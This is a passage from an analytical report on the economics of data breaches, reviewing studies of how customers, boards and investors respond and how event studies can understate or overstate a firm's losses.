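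Customers in India also kept buying after a breach but changed how they paid. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studied a breach at a food delivery platform that exposed names, email addresses and passwords but no payment details. Digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash, and the gap disappeared within three months. The number of customers joining or leaving barely changed. The paper found even weaker effects after breaches at a bank and an online grocer.

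The most embarrassing breach in this literature is probably that of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking extramarital affairs. Hackers took the personal information of all its users, so Turjeman and Feinberg (2023), in *When the Data Are Out*, had no unaffected group to compare them with. They instead matched users who had joined in a given period with users who had joined earlier, to account for how people's use of the site normally changes after they join.

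Users searched and sent messages less often after the breach and deleted more photos, but by the third week their behavior had begun to return to normal. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019), an account of the research, reports a sample of 43,000 paying male users in the United States and calls the average fall in activity "surprisingly modest". The site made its money from messages, so the fall reduced its income. The breach may also have deterred people from joining, which data on existing users would not capture.

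Molitor found in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* that a breach of more than 380 million customer records lowered one hospitality company's revenue for about two months. A dip that short does little damage over a year. If revenue fell by 6 percent for two months and then recovered fully, the year's revenue would be only 1 percent lower.

### Home Depot and its nearest competitor

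Home Depot's customers should have been able to switch easily to its main competitor, Lowe's, which sells much the same goods. Hydari and colleagues obtained a large bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores. The records covered 20 weeks in 2014, and about half of those weeks came before the company's breach became public in September.

The breach affected every store at once, so the researchers compared stores by how easily their customers could go elsewhere. Of the stores, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles and 114 did not. If angry customers switched, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

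The estimated difference in sales was zero, and it stayed close to zero when the researchers varied the distance from one to six miles. But the estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from its standard error gives a range from a 16 percent fall in sales to a 19 percent rise. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 percent.

A loss much smaller than 5 percent would still matter to Home Depot. Its stores sold about $80 billion of goods that year, so a 1 percent fall in sales would be $800 million. If each lost dollar of sales cost the company 20 cents of profit, it would lose $160 million a year, close to the $200 million the breach cost it after insurance. The study's design also cannot detect a fall that affected all stores equally, for example if people everywhere put off renovating their kitchens. The study is good evidence against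 a mass departure of customers but not against a small one.

Home Depot's managers apparently did not expect to lose customers either. When the company warned investors about the breach, it listed legal claims and repairs among the risks but not lost sales. Their view seems to have been common. In a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 80 percent of respondents said their company's leaders did not see losing confidential data as a possible loss of revenue, SecurityWeek reported.

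### Patients with a choice of hospital

Kwon and Johnson found that patients did not react to a single recent breach but appeared to react to several. They matched 406 cases of hospitals breached between 2007 and 2013 with 355 controls from similar hospitals that had no breach. They compared the change in visits from the year before the breach to the year after.

A breach within the year had no significant effect on outpatient visits or admissions, but the number of breaches over three years and the number of records they exposed did. These effects were significant only in what the researchers call competitive markets, where a hospital's local share is between about 1.4 and 17.6 percent.

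The size of the effect is hard to believe. Converted from logarithms, the coefficients imply that each additional breach was associated with about 23 percent fewer outpatient visits and 46 percent fewer admissions, or 63 percent fewer admissions in competitive markets. Few hospitals could survive such losses, and patients would surely have noticed so many closures.

The method may explain these figures. The researchers matched hospitals on whether they had a breach in a particular year, so the comparison for a single breach is fairly credible. Hospitals with several breaches in three years may differ from those with one in ways the matching did not account for. For instance, bad management could cause both repeated breaches and a loss of patients.

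A much smaller effect is more plausible. Paubox, which sells secure email to health care providers, describes a study of 12 California hospitals in which a breach reduced visits by an average of 4.65 percent. Visits fell less where missing care would have harmed patients.

### Sales growth, profit margins and reputation

The loss appears larger in company accounts than in customer records. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had been attacked with similar companies that had not. Sales growth was significantly lower for three years after attacks in which outsiders took financial information. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), a summary of their paper, puts the drop at 3.2 percentage points on average, 3.4 at large companies and 5.4 at retailers. Small companies had no significant decline.

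These are large effects if they last. A company that would have grown by 5 percent a year grows by only 1.8 percent, which leaves its sales about 9 percent lower after three years. For a retailer, the shortfall would be about 15 percent. Yet the share prices of these companies fell by only 1.12 percent on average when the attack became public. Either investors badly underestimated the damage, the companies later regained the sales, or something other than the attack slowed their growth.

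The last explanation is probably partly right. Kamiya and colleagues also found that attackers tend to succeed against companies with high valuations and good growth prospects. Growth at such companies often slows even without a breach. Matching breached companies with similar ones reduces this problem only to the extent that the researchers measured the relevant similarities. The researchers found no general decline in profitability, although it fell at large companies and makers of durable goods.

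Dalmadge (2025), in *The Impact of Data Breach on Short-Term Profit Margins*, studied 441 breaches at 166 companies and found no decline in margins either. Retailers' margins fell, but not significantly. A company can lose sales without its margin falling if its costs fall in proportion, so this result does not contradict the one on sales growth.

Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, estimated the value of 45 companies' reputations. The estimated value rose by 26 to 29 percent after an average breach but fell by 5 to 9 percent after the largest ones. Both effects were concentrated in industries that sell to consumers.

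An ordinary breach probably does not improve a company's reputation by a quarter. FDD (2020), an American policy institute, found similar gains in a small sample and attributed them to media exposure and familiarity. People may know the company's name better without trusting it more with their data. The fall in reputation after the largest breaches is more plausible and fits the finding that a few severe breaches account for much of the average loss in share prices.

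### The fall in Target's earnings

Target is the usual example of a company whose customers punished it for a breach. Intruders were in its systems from November 27 to December 15, 2013, and Target disclosed the breach on December 19, in the last week of Christmas shopping. Its earnings before interest and taxes fell almost 29 percent, from $5.52 billion in the four quarters before the breach to $3.94 billion in the four quarters after.

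The NBER summary attributes the entire drop to the breach, citing fewer shoppers, response costs and money set aside for lawsuits. Direct expenses can explain only a small part of the drop. According to SecurityWeek, Target estimated that it had spent as much as $61 million by the following February 1. Even the $292 million total it eventually reported would be only 18 percent of the drop.

The other $1.3 billion includes whatever Target lost because shoppers stayed away, but also the effects of unrelated problems that year, such as heavy losses on a new chain of stores in Canada, which it opened in 2013 and decided to close in early 2015. Comparing one company's earnings before and after a breach cannot separate these causes. Target probably did lose a meaningful amount from shoppers staying away, because even a brief drop in sales is expensive just before Christmas, but the published figures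 do not show how much.

### When leaving is worth the trouble

A customer has reason to leave when the harm they expect to avoid is greater than the cost of switching:

(q − r)h > k

Here q is the customer's estimate of the chance that a future breach will harm them if they stay, and r is their estimate if they switch to the best alternative. The size of the harm is h, and k is the cost of switching, including any loss of quality or convenience. The table applies this rule to three invented customers, each of whom thinks leaving would reduce the chance of harm by 2 percentage points.

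| Customer | Harm from a breach | Expected gain from leaving | Cost of switching | Leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper whose bank refunds fraud | $50 | $1 | $5 | No |
| Hospital patient | $1,000 | $20 | $200 | No |
| Business whose supplier stores its customers' data | $5 million | $100,000 | $60,000 | **Yes** |

For most consumers, h is small. Card issuers refunded fraudulent charges after Home Depot's breach, so cardholders lost mainly time. In the 2016 survey, 32 percent of respondents said that the breach had caused them no loss or inconvenience. Leaving also can't protect data that thieves already have, which may be why so many Ashley Madison users deleted their photos but kept using the site.

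The difference between q and r is often small as well. A customer who never hears of the breach has no reason to raise q. One who hears of it may conclude that every company is equally careless, as many patients in the Ponemon surveys did. Hydari and colleagues argue that news of one breach barely changes a consumer's estimate of the chance of another, because outsiders cannot see how good a company's security is. Shoppers could not have known from Target's breach, for example, that Home Depot would be breached next.

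Sometimes customers have no real alternative, or k is very high. A Facebook user who leaves loses contact with friends who stay. In 2018 the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook then put up a page that told users whether they were affected. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 380 users before and after these notifications, and 183 of them again six months later.

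At first, victims trusted Facebook less than other users did and were less inclined to keep using it, but the differences were small and had disappeared after six months. As in the study of the retailer, the comparison shows only how victims differed from other users, who may also have become less trusting. In a follow-up experiment with 653 people, Schlackl and colleagues found that victims who could not easily leave a platform came to view it more favorably, apparently to reduce the discomfort of staying with a company they distrusted.

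Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* warns companies not to mistake continued use for renewed confidence. Customers who stayed only because they had no good alternative may leave if one appears. For the company's incentive to prevent breaches today, however, a customer who stays unwillingly counts about as much as one who stays happily.

### Business customers

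A business that buys from a breached supplier often has more to lose than a consumer does. The breach may expose the business's own customers' data or stop its operations, and the business may have to explain this to regulators. Businesses are also more likely to notice a breach, since they can employ people to assess their suppliers' security.

Business customers can also act before a breach. They can require a security audit before signing, and write contracts that oblige the supplier to report breaches, pay for the damage or accept early termination. Their procurement rules may exclude a supplier that fails a security review, even if users like the product. Consumers who click "accept" on a standard contract can't do any of this.

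Companies that accept payment cards must meet the card industry's data security standard, known as PCI DSS. Hydari and colleagues argue that the industry created the standard largely because US law makes card issuers, rather than cardholders, responsible for most disputed payments. The issuers' side therefore had a reason, which shoppers lacked, to demand security from retailers. Such demands do not guarantee good security, since the standard was in force when intruders took card data from Target and Home Depot.

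Losing one business customer can also hurt a company far more than losing one shopper. A supplier with 20 equally large customers loses 5 percent of its revenue when one leaves. American Superconductor was an extreme case because it depended on Sinovel for most of its revenue.

But business customers can find it harder to leave quickly. Replacing software that runs a company's accounts or networks may take a year or more, and a contract may commit the buyer to pay until it expires. Some of the penalty will then come when contracts are up for renewal, long after the few days that most event studies cover. Investors may anticipate it, but they cannot see which customers plan to leave. The studies of shoppers, patients and app users above do not show how large this delayed loss is.

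Buyers write these terms mainly to protect themselves. They have good reason to punish a supplier that exposes their data or interrupts their work, but much less reason to punish one that loses only its own secrets.

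## What breaches cost chief executives and security officers

Heads of technology are more likely to lose their jobs after a breach. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of chief executives, whose total pay does not clearly fall.

These personal losses matter because executives, not shareholders, decide how much a company spends on security. Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026) describe the share-price evidence as a mix of small negative, flat and even positive effects. But a breach that costs shareholders little can still end an executive's career, so executives may try harder to prevent breaches than the share price alone would suggest.

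### How an executive's own losses change the decision

The invented company from the first section loses $100 million if it has a breach and does best for its shareholders by spending $10 million on security. If its chief executive owns 0.1 percent of the shares, she bears $1,000 of every $1 million the company spends and $100,000 of the loss from a breach. If she had nothing else at stake, she would also choose to have the company spend $10 million.

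Now suppose a breach raises the chance that the board dismisses her by d, and that losing her job would cost her J in pay and future prospects. If k is her share of the company, she acts as if the company's loss were

L + dJ/k

The last term is large because it is divided by k. If J is $10 million and d is 5 percentage points, her expected loss from dismissal is only $500,000. But she bears a thousandth of the cost of security, so she would be willing to spend as if the breach cost the company an extra $500 million.

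| Rise in the chance of dismissal | Loss she acts on ($m) | Security spending she chooses ($m) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 point | 200 | 18 | 14% |
| 5 points | 600 | 39 | 8% |
| 8 points | 900 | **50** | 7% |
| 20 points | 2,100 | 82 | 4% |

A rise of 8 points would lead her to spend $50 million, the best amount for society in this example, although shareholders would prefer $10 million. A larger rise would lead her to spend more than is best even for society.

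A bonus that depends on this year's profit could remove much of her incentive to spend on security, because it makes her bear more of the cost today, while a breach may come years later. Suppose the bonus raises her share of security spending from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and leaves her share of the losses from a breach unchanged. With a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of dismissal, she would then spend about $12 million on security instead of $39 million.

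Executives' attitudes to risk also seem to matter. *Does CIO risk appetite matter?* (2019) reports fewer breaches at companies whose chief information officer, the head of computer systems, was more risk-averse. The relationship was stronger when the chief executive was also risk-averse. But cautious people may choose to work at cautious companies, so the finding does not show that replacing a bold executive would prevent breaches.

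### Who leaves after a breach

*The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (Banker and Feng, 2019) is the most informative study of departures because it separates breaches by cause and compares several executives. Chief information officers were 72 percent more likely to leave after a breach caused by a deficient system, such as one the company had failed to patch. If 10 percent of them would otherwise leave in a given year, about 17 percent would leave after such a breach.

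Banker and Feng found no such increase after breaches that resulted from fraud or human error, such as an employee losing a laptop. Chief executives were more likely to leave after system failures and human errors, while chief financial officers were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach. This pattern makes it more believable that the breaches caused the departures. If breached companies were badly run and replaced all their executives more often, chief financial officers should have left more often too.

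The fraud category includes employees who sell confidential information they are allowed to see. An insider could steal an AI developer's weights in much the same way, and the result suggests that boards may not blame the head of technology for the theft.

Banker and Feng write in LSE Business Review that they studied 348 companies between 2008 and 2016 and counted only forced departures, excluding retirements, promotions, deaths and departures due to mergers. That is sensible, but companies often call a forced departure a retirement, so the study may have missed some dismissals.

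*Learning from Digital Failures?* (Say and Vasudeva, 2020) found a far larger effect among 1,807 listed US companies from 2005 to 2016. Companies in the sample were about ten times as likely to replace their chief technology officer after a breach of personal data. The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from about three to almost 40 times, and the sample contained only around 150 company-years with a breach.

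The result also depends heavily on the statistical model. The normal departure rate was about 5 percent, and Say and Vasudeva's summary statistics imply that, before any adjustment, it was only about half a percentage point higher in years with a breach. The tenfold increase appears only after they control for company size, past performance and other characteristics. Banker and Feng's 72 percent is a more plausible guide.

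The evidence on chief executives conflicts. *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* (Lending, Minnick and Schorno, 2018) studied 271 US breaches between 2004 and 2012 and found that companies were more likely to replace both their chief executive and chief technology officer afterward. But a 2018 study of attacks by outsiders, by Kamiya and colleagues, found no significant increase in chief executives' departures. Researchers at Warwick Business School also found that chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs, according to SDM's *Study Shows Cyber Attacks Have Lasting Impact on How Firms Are Run* (2019).

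Small samples could explain much of this disagreement. Kamiya and colleagues had executive data for only 88 attacks. If one chief executive in ten leaves in an ordinary year, a rough calculation suggests their comparison could easily have missed an increase of 7 percentage points a year. In the example above, even a 5-point increase would nearly quadruple security spending. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that breaches don't make chief executives more likely to lose their jobs.

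Surveys can overstate how often cyberattacks lead to leadership changes. Security Magazine's *One third of organizations changed leadership after a cyberattack* reports that a third of organizations in a survey sponsored by Rubrik, a data security company, had changed their leadership after an attack. But nearly all of the more than 1,600 respondents had experienced an attack in the past year, and the average was 47 attacks. Almost any leadership change at these organizations would therefore have come after an attack, whatever the reason for the change.

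### How boards change chief executives' pay

After a breach, boards seem to change the form of a chief executive's pay more than the amount. Using the same comparison with similar companies as for sales growth, Kamiya and colleagues found that bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the chief executive's total pay. For someone who earns $10 million a year, that is $500,000.

Chief executives' total pay did not change significantly after a breach. More detailed results that Kamiya and colleagues presented in 2020 show an average fall of about 6 percent, so a modest cut is possible. A chief executive's own shares would add little to her losses. If she held $50 million of stock, the average fall of 1.12 percent after a theft of financial data would cost her $560,000.

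The boards also shifted pay from stock options to restricted stock. Options fell by 6.6 percentage points as a proportion of total pay, while restricted stock rose by 10.4 points. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth nothing if the shares end below that price, however far below. Restricted stock consists of ordinary shares that the executive cannot sell for some years, and she loses money whenever their price falls.

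Stock options can reward a chief executive for taking a security risk that restricted shares would discourage. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and she is considering a cut to the security budget. The cut would raise the share price to $102 if nothing went wrong, but there is a 5 percent chance of a breach that would leave the price at $57. The average price after the cut would be $99.75, so shareholders would lose an average of 25 cents a share, as would she on any restricted shares she held. But an option to buy at $100 would be worth an average of $1.90 when it expired if she made the cut, and nothing if she didn't.

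Kamiya and colleagues concluded in 2021 that boards become less willing to take risks after an attack. The 2020 results support this, because attacked companies also became 19 percentage points more likely to give the board or one of its committees explicit responsibility for overseeing risk. These changes may make executives more careful about the next breach, but a chief executive whose company has never had one will respond to them only if she expects her own board to react the same way.

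The Warwick researchers found almost the opposite effect on pay. Chief executives of attacked companies were more likely to receive higher total and incentive pay over the next five years, while average pay for those at companies that had not been attacked fell by more than $2 million, Retail Insight Network reported. Daniele Bianchi, one of the researchers, said that breached companies typically responded "by investing more in the existing CEO".

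Average pay fell surprisingly far at companies with no breach, possibly because a few chief executives had received exceptionally large awards at the start of the period. If so, the attacked companies would look generous by comparison. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021), which appears to be a later version of the same research, also found a significant change in chief executives' pay, but its final sample contained only 58 attacks. The larger study by Kamiya and colleagues is more reliable and found neither a large cut nor a large increase.

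### Target, Equifax, Coupang and Microsoft

Well-known departures suggest a larger personal penalty than the averages do. Target's chief information officer, Beth Jacob, resigned in March 2014, less than three months after the retailer disclosed its breach. Its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, resigned in May, though Target's losses in Canada may also have contributed to his departure.

The link is clearer at Equifax. Kamiya and colleagues note that the company announced it was replacing its chief information officer and chief security officer eight days after it disclosed the breach. Its chief executive, Richard Smith, left less than two weeks later. Equifax described all three departures as retirements, so a study that excluded retirements could miss them.

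Coupang, an online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea, disclosed in November 2025 that a breach had exposed data from about 33.7 million customer accounts. Park Dae-jun, who ran the Korean business, resigned the next month, but Bom Kim, the founder and chief executive of the American parent company, did not. Kim controls most of the parent's voting shares, which makes it hard for other shareholders to remove him. Several AI developers also have founders or chief executives with unusual control, so an ordinary board's response to a breach may not reliably predict what would happen to these leaders.

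Microsoft kept its chief executive, Satya Nadella, after Chinese state hackers read US officials' email in 2023. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then made part of senior executives' pay depend on security. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year, but his total pay rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock awards.

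Tying pay to security gives executives a reason besides fear of dismissal to act before a breach. The effect depends on how much pay is at stake and how the board measures security. Most of Nadella's pay came from stock, whose value depends far more on Microsoft's growth than on its security. If the board rewards executives for completing security projects, they may prioritize the ones that are easiest to count.

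Microsoft's business was also thriving, and boards have less reason to dismiss a chief executive whose company is doing well. The opposite may be true for heads of technology. Say and Vasudeva found that companies were more likely to replace them after a breach when the company was doing better than its competitors or than it had in the past. Such companies may be better able to cope with the disruption, or may want to show that the breach was an exception.

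Losing a job can also be a milder penalty than it looks. Capital One disclosed in July 2019 that an intruder had obtained the personal information of more than 100 million customers. That November it replaced its security chief, Michael Johnson, but kept him as an adviser, according to CIO Africa's *7 security incidents that cost CISOs their jobs*. A study that counted only changes of job title would treat his case like an outright dismissal.

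### Legal penalties for hiding a breach

The best-known criminal conviction of a security officer, that of Uber's Joe Sullivan, was for concealing a breach rather than failing to prevent it. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell the agency about the new one.

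Uber's new management fired Sullivan in 2017 and disclosed the breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years of probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its executive Timothy Brown in October 2023, after the suspected Russian attack on the company's software. The case tested how far an executive's liability might extend when there was no secret payment to hackers. It was the SEC's first lawsuit against a computer security executive over a cybersecurity issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*.

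According to NYU Law's summary of the amended complaint, the SEC accused SolarWinds of serious, long-standing security weaknesses and of misleading investors about them. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. The remaining fraud claims were narrow and concerned the company's statements about its security, not the breach itself, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

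The SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, and cannot bring the same claims again. No court ruled on the remaining claims, although some reports said that Brown had been cleared. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The two sides had told the court in July that they had a settlement in principle. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that their final agreement does not explain what changed.

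Brown was still SolarWinds' chief information security officer when the case ended, but he had spent two years as a defendant, which other security officers might reasonably want to avoid. They could do so by protecting their systems better or by being more honest in public. They could also document fewer weaknesses, though companies are less likely to fix weaknesses they haven't recorded. Industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would discourage security officers from documenting them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*.

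### Blame without control of the budget

A penalty improves security only if the person who faces it can reduce the risk. A security officer can choose which systems to protect first and how closely to watch for intruders, but often needs other executives to approve a larger budget or rules that slow the company's work. If the chief executive sets the budget and expects the board to blame the security officer, the officer's fear of dismissal does not affect the chief executive's budget decision.

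Say and Vasudeva found evidence that companies sometimes use heads of technology as scapegoats. Replacing the chief technology officer had no significant effect on the chance of another breach. Selling businesses unrelated to the company's main one reduced the rate of repeat breaches by 58 percent, perhaps because a simpler company is easier to protect. Banker and Feng warn that a dismissal may be only symbolic if nothing else changes.

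The departing executives may still have been at fault despite these results. A new head of technology may need several years to repair neglected systems, and the study may have included too few repeat breaches to detect a small improvement. The threat of dismissal could also make executives more careful before a breach, even if dismissing them afterward achieves nothing.

A company can have its security officer take the blame for a breach at little cost. Suppose the officer faces a 20 percent chance of a breach each year, a breach raises the chance of dismissal by 7 percentage points, and losing the job would cost the officer $1 million. The officer's expected loss is $14,000 a year. Even if the officer demands that much in extra salary, the company pays far less than it would for a serious increase in security.

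Whom the security officer reports to may also matter. In *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, Gao (2023) found that companies that gave more attention to security tended to have lower operating income. This relationship was weaker when the security officer reported to someone outside the technology department, such as the chief executive. A technology chief who has to deliver new products on time may be tempted to overrule a security officer who wants to delay them. But Gao measured income, not breaches, so the finding does not show that reporting outside the technology department makes a company safer.

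The distinction between blame and control could be especially important at an AI developer, because the strongest protections for weights could slow research and a security officer usually cannot impose them alone. For the threat of dismissal to encourage these protections, it would have to apply to the executives who decide how fast the company develops its models.

### Reasons to delay disclosure

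Harsher punishment for a breach can encourage executives to hide it. Suppose disclosing a breach would cost an executive D. If she hides it, there is a probability q that it comes out anyway, in which case she loses D plus an extra penalty for concealment, H. Looking only at her own losses, she discloses if

q(D + H) > D

If D is $2 million and q is 30 percent, H must be more than about $4.7 million. If the board makes breaches twice as costly for her by raising D to $4 million, the penalty for concealment must also double. When the chance of discovery is only 5 percent, H must be at least 19 times as large as D. Thefts that disrupt nothing and harm no customers directly are the easiest to hide, and many thefts of trade secrets fit that description.

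Executives can also gain from a short delay in disclosing a breach. Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of Equifax's US businesses, worked out that the company had been breached and sold his shares before the public knew. He avoided a loss of more than $117,000 and was later sentenced to four months in prison for insider trading. Most executives who delay disclosure do not commit a crime, but they may gain time to find another job, collect a bonus or prepare a more favorable account of the breach.

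US rules give executives some discretion over when to disclose a breach, because the SEC's four-day deadline starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but executives still have to judge how serious the incident is.

Investors may not punish slow reporting much either. Kamiya and colleagues (2020) found that share prices fell further when a company had taken longer to discover an attack, but not when it had taken longer to report one it knew about. Both results come from a small part of the sample, at most 67 attacks, and the first was significant only at the 10 percent level.

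Gao found that breached companies notified the SEC sooner when they paid their technology and security executives more, and later when they paid their other executives more. This may be because other executives have more to lose from a fall in the share price, while technology executives have more to lose from a reputation for hiding breaches. Companies that pay their technology executives more may also detect and investigate breaches faster.

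In Gao's study, more cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the link between technology executives' pay and faster notification and strengthened the link between other executives' pay and slower notification. Directors with this experience may insist on a fuller investigation before the company gives notice, or they may know better how much the rules allow it to leave out.

It is also hard to tell from public records whether an executive prevented breaches or failed to report them. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker studied companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US share index, between 2005 and 2013. Companies whose chief executive had IT expertise reported more breaches, which the researchers attribute to better detection and reporting. Companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise reported fewer, which they attribute to better prevention, but those finance chiefs may instead have been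 better at keeping breaches quiet. A board that based bonuses on the number of reported breaches would have the same difficulty, and would give its executives another reason not to report them.

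## How event studies can misstate a firm's loss

The average fall in share price after a breach is announced can differ from L, the breached firm's private loss, for several reasons. One is that when executives hide a breach, researchers cannot measure how the share price would have reacted to it. For ordinary breaches, some errors make the loss look too small and others too large, but for stolen secrets most make it look too small.

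### Breaches that companies hide

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they hid until customers, hackers or other outsiders revealed them. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 percent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, but by 3.56 percent in the month after outsiders revealed a hidden one (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

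The sample covered 2010 to 2015 and included 143 disclosed attacks, 47 hidden ones and 86 that the companies called immaterial. The average loss across the disclosed and hidden attacks was about 1.4 percent, twice the average for disclosed attacks alone. Researchers who relied only on companies' own announcements could therefore miss half of the average loss. Most researchers use news reports, which also cover some attacks that outsiders revealed, so their error should be smaller.

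The figure for hidden attacks may be too high, because investors learn about the attack and the concealment at the same time. They may lower the share price partly because they no longer trust the managers. Amir, Levi and Livne tried to adjust for this and still found that companies hid the worse attacks. Measures of damage that don't depend on share prices support this finding only weakly. Hidden attacks scored 4.92 on a ten-point severity index and disclosed ones 4.32, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

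Event studies omit breaches that never become public, which could instead lead them to overstate the average loss. If nobody learns that a company lost its customers' records, no customers leave and no regulator fines it, so its loss may be close to zero. A company deciding how much to spend on security should count these breaches too. If half of all breaches stayed secret and cost nothing, the average loss per breach would be half of what an event study finds.

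This argument does not work for stolen secrets, because a competitor can use them whether or not the public knows about the theft.

### News that leaks before the announcement

Months can pass between a breach and its announcement. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 89 days to disclose it, among the 385 breaches with these dates available. It also describes 30 New York Stock Exchange companies whose data criminals stole at the same time through the file transfer service MOVEit. The first disclosures came four to five months later, and the largest group of companies took more than a year to disclose.

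Before a breach is disclosed, employees, investigators and the hackers can trade on what they know. If their trades push the share price down before the event window opens, the event study misses that part of the loss.

Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, looked for informed trading in put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price and so become more valuable when the share price falls. They compared about 50 breached companies with similar companies in the two months before each breach announcement. The logarithm of the number of outstanding put options was 0.36 to 0.75 higher at the breached companies, which is 43 to 112 percent more options if the logarithms are natural. Mitts and Talley describe the effect as about 15 percent, but they divided the difference by the average logarithm, which does not give a percentage change.

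*Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found similar patterns beginning about three and nine months before announcements. Neither result identifies the traders, who could be hackers, people the hackers tipped off or company insiders.

Some insiders seem to sell before a breach is announced. *Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Zhaoxin Lin and colleagues, covers insiders' sales before 192 breaches, excluding sales that fit an insider's usual yearly pattern. It reports that selling in the three months before the news saved each insider an average of $35,017. Since share prices fell by an average of 1.44 percent, each insider probably sold around $2.4 million of stock, which is too little to move a large company's share price much.

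Evidence of informed trading therefore shows that someone knew about the breach, but not how far the price had already fallen. Such trading can move the price a lot when traders have precise information and bet heavily on it. In one case, hackers stole companies' earnings announcements before publication and passed them to traders. Share prices already reflected up to half of the news by the time markets reopened after the official release. If news of breaches leaked to the same extent, the true loss could be up to twice the measured one.

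Disclosure laws may not solve this problem. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded on attacks their companies withheld, but did so less when state law clearly required disclosure. Chen, Hilary and Tian (2025), in *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, found that insiders' profits from selling rose after states introduced such laws, although they were lower where the laws were stricter. Both findings could be right, because a manager who knows the company must disclose a breach has more to gain from selling first, but also more to fear from a strict law.

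### Dating breaches by the sale of stolen data

Brau and colleagues tried to measure the leaked part of the loss directly. They used records of the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach and where criminals sell stolen data. They dated each breach to the week when offers to sell a company's data first rose to an unusually high level and stayed there.

Brau and colleagues found episodes of heavy selling before companies disclosed 81 breaches. Share prices fell by an average of 5.25 percent in the five weeks after the heavy selling. They fell by only 0.75 percent in the five weeks after the disclosure, which was not significant. If both figures are right, the reaction to the disclosure captures only about an eighth of the total loss. The study also found 245 episodes of heavy selling with no later disclosure, after which share prices fell by an average of 3.53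 percent.

These estimates are questionable. A 5.25 percent loss would take more than $1 billion off the value of a $20 billion company, which seems far too much for a typical batch of stolen logins. Nobody has confirmed that the 245 episodes were breaches, and sellers sometimes advertise old or nonexistent data. Two of the five researchers also work for the company that supplied the dark web records. The results give good reason to suspect that some of the loss comes before the announcement, but they are too uncertain to justify multiplying other estimates by eight.

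### When investors already suspect a breach

Investors do not need inside information to anticipate a breach. Suppose a firm is worth V without a breach and V − L with one, and investors think there is a probability q that a breach has happened. Before the news, the firm's market value is

(1 − q)V + q(V − L) = V − qL

Once the breach is certain, the value is V − L. The news therefore lowers it by only

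(1 − q)L

If L is $100 million and q is 5 percent, an event study finds a loss of $95 million, which is close enough for most purposes. If q is 50 percent, it finds only $50 million. Dividing the measured fall by 1 − q gives the true loss, but researchers rarely know q.

For most companies on most days, q is probably well below 5 percent. It can be much higher when a company's website has been down for days, when thieves are already offering its data for sale, or when a supplier it shares with many other companies has announced a breach.

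Amir, Levi and Livne estimated in 2018 that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40 percent chance that one has happened. If so, the 0.72 percent fall after disclosed attacks would reflect only 60 percent of the true loss, which would be 1.2 percent. They assumed that the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, which must then be twice the average, or 1.44 percent. Dividing this by the 3.56 percent loss from hidden attacks gives 40 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread, and it seems too high for a company with no outward sign of trouble.

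News of a breach also changes what investors expect, which may be why share prices fall at other companies in the victim's industry. Jiang, Khanna, Yang and Zhou (2024) found that these falls were larger at companies that held similar data. Investors may conclude that attacks across the industry are more likely than they had thought, or that regulators will become stricter.

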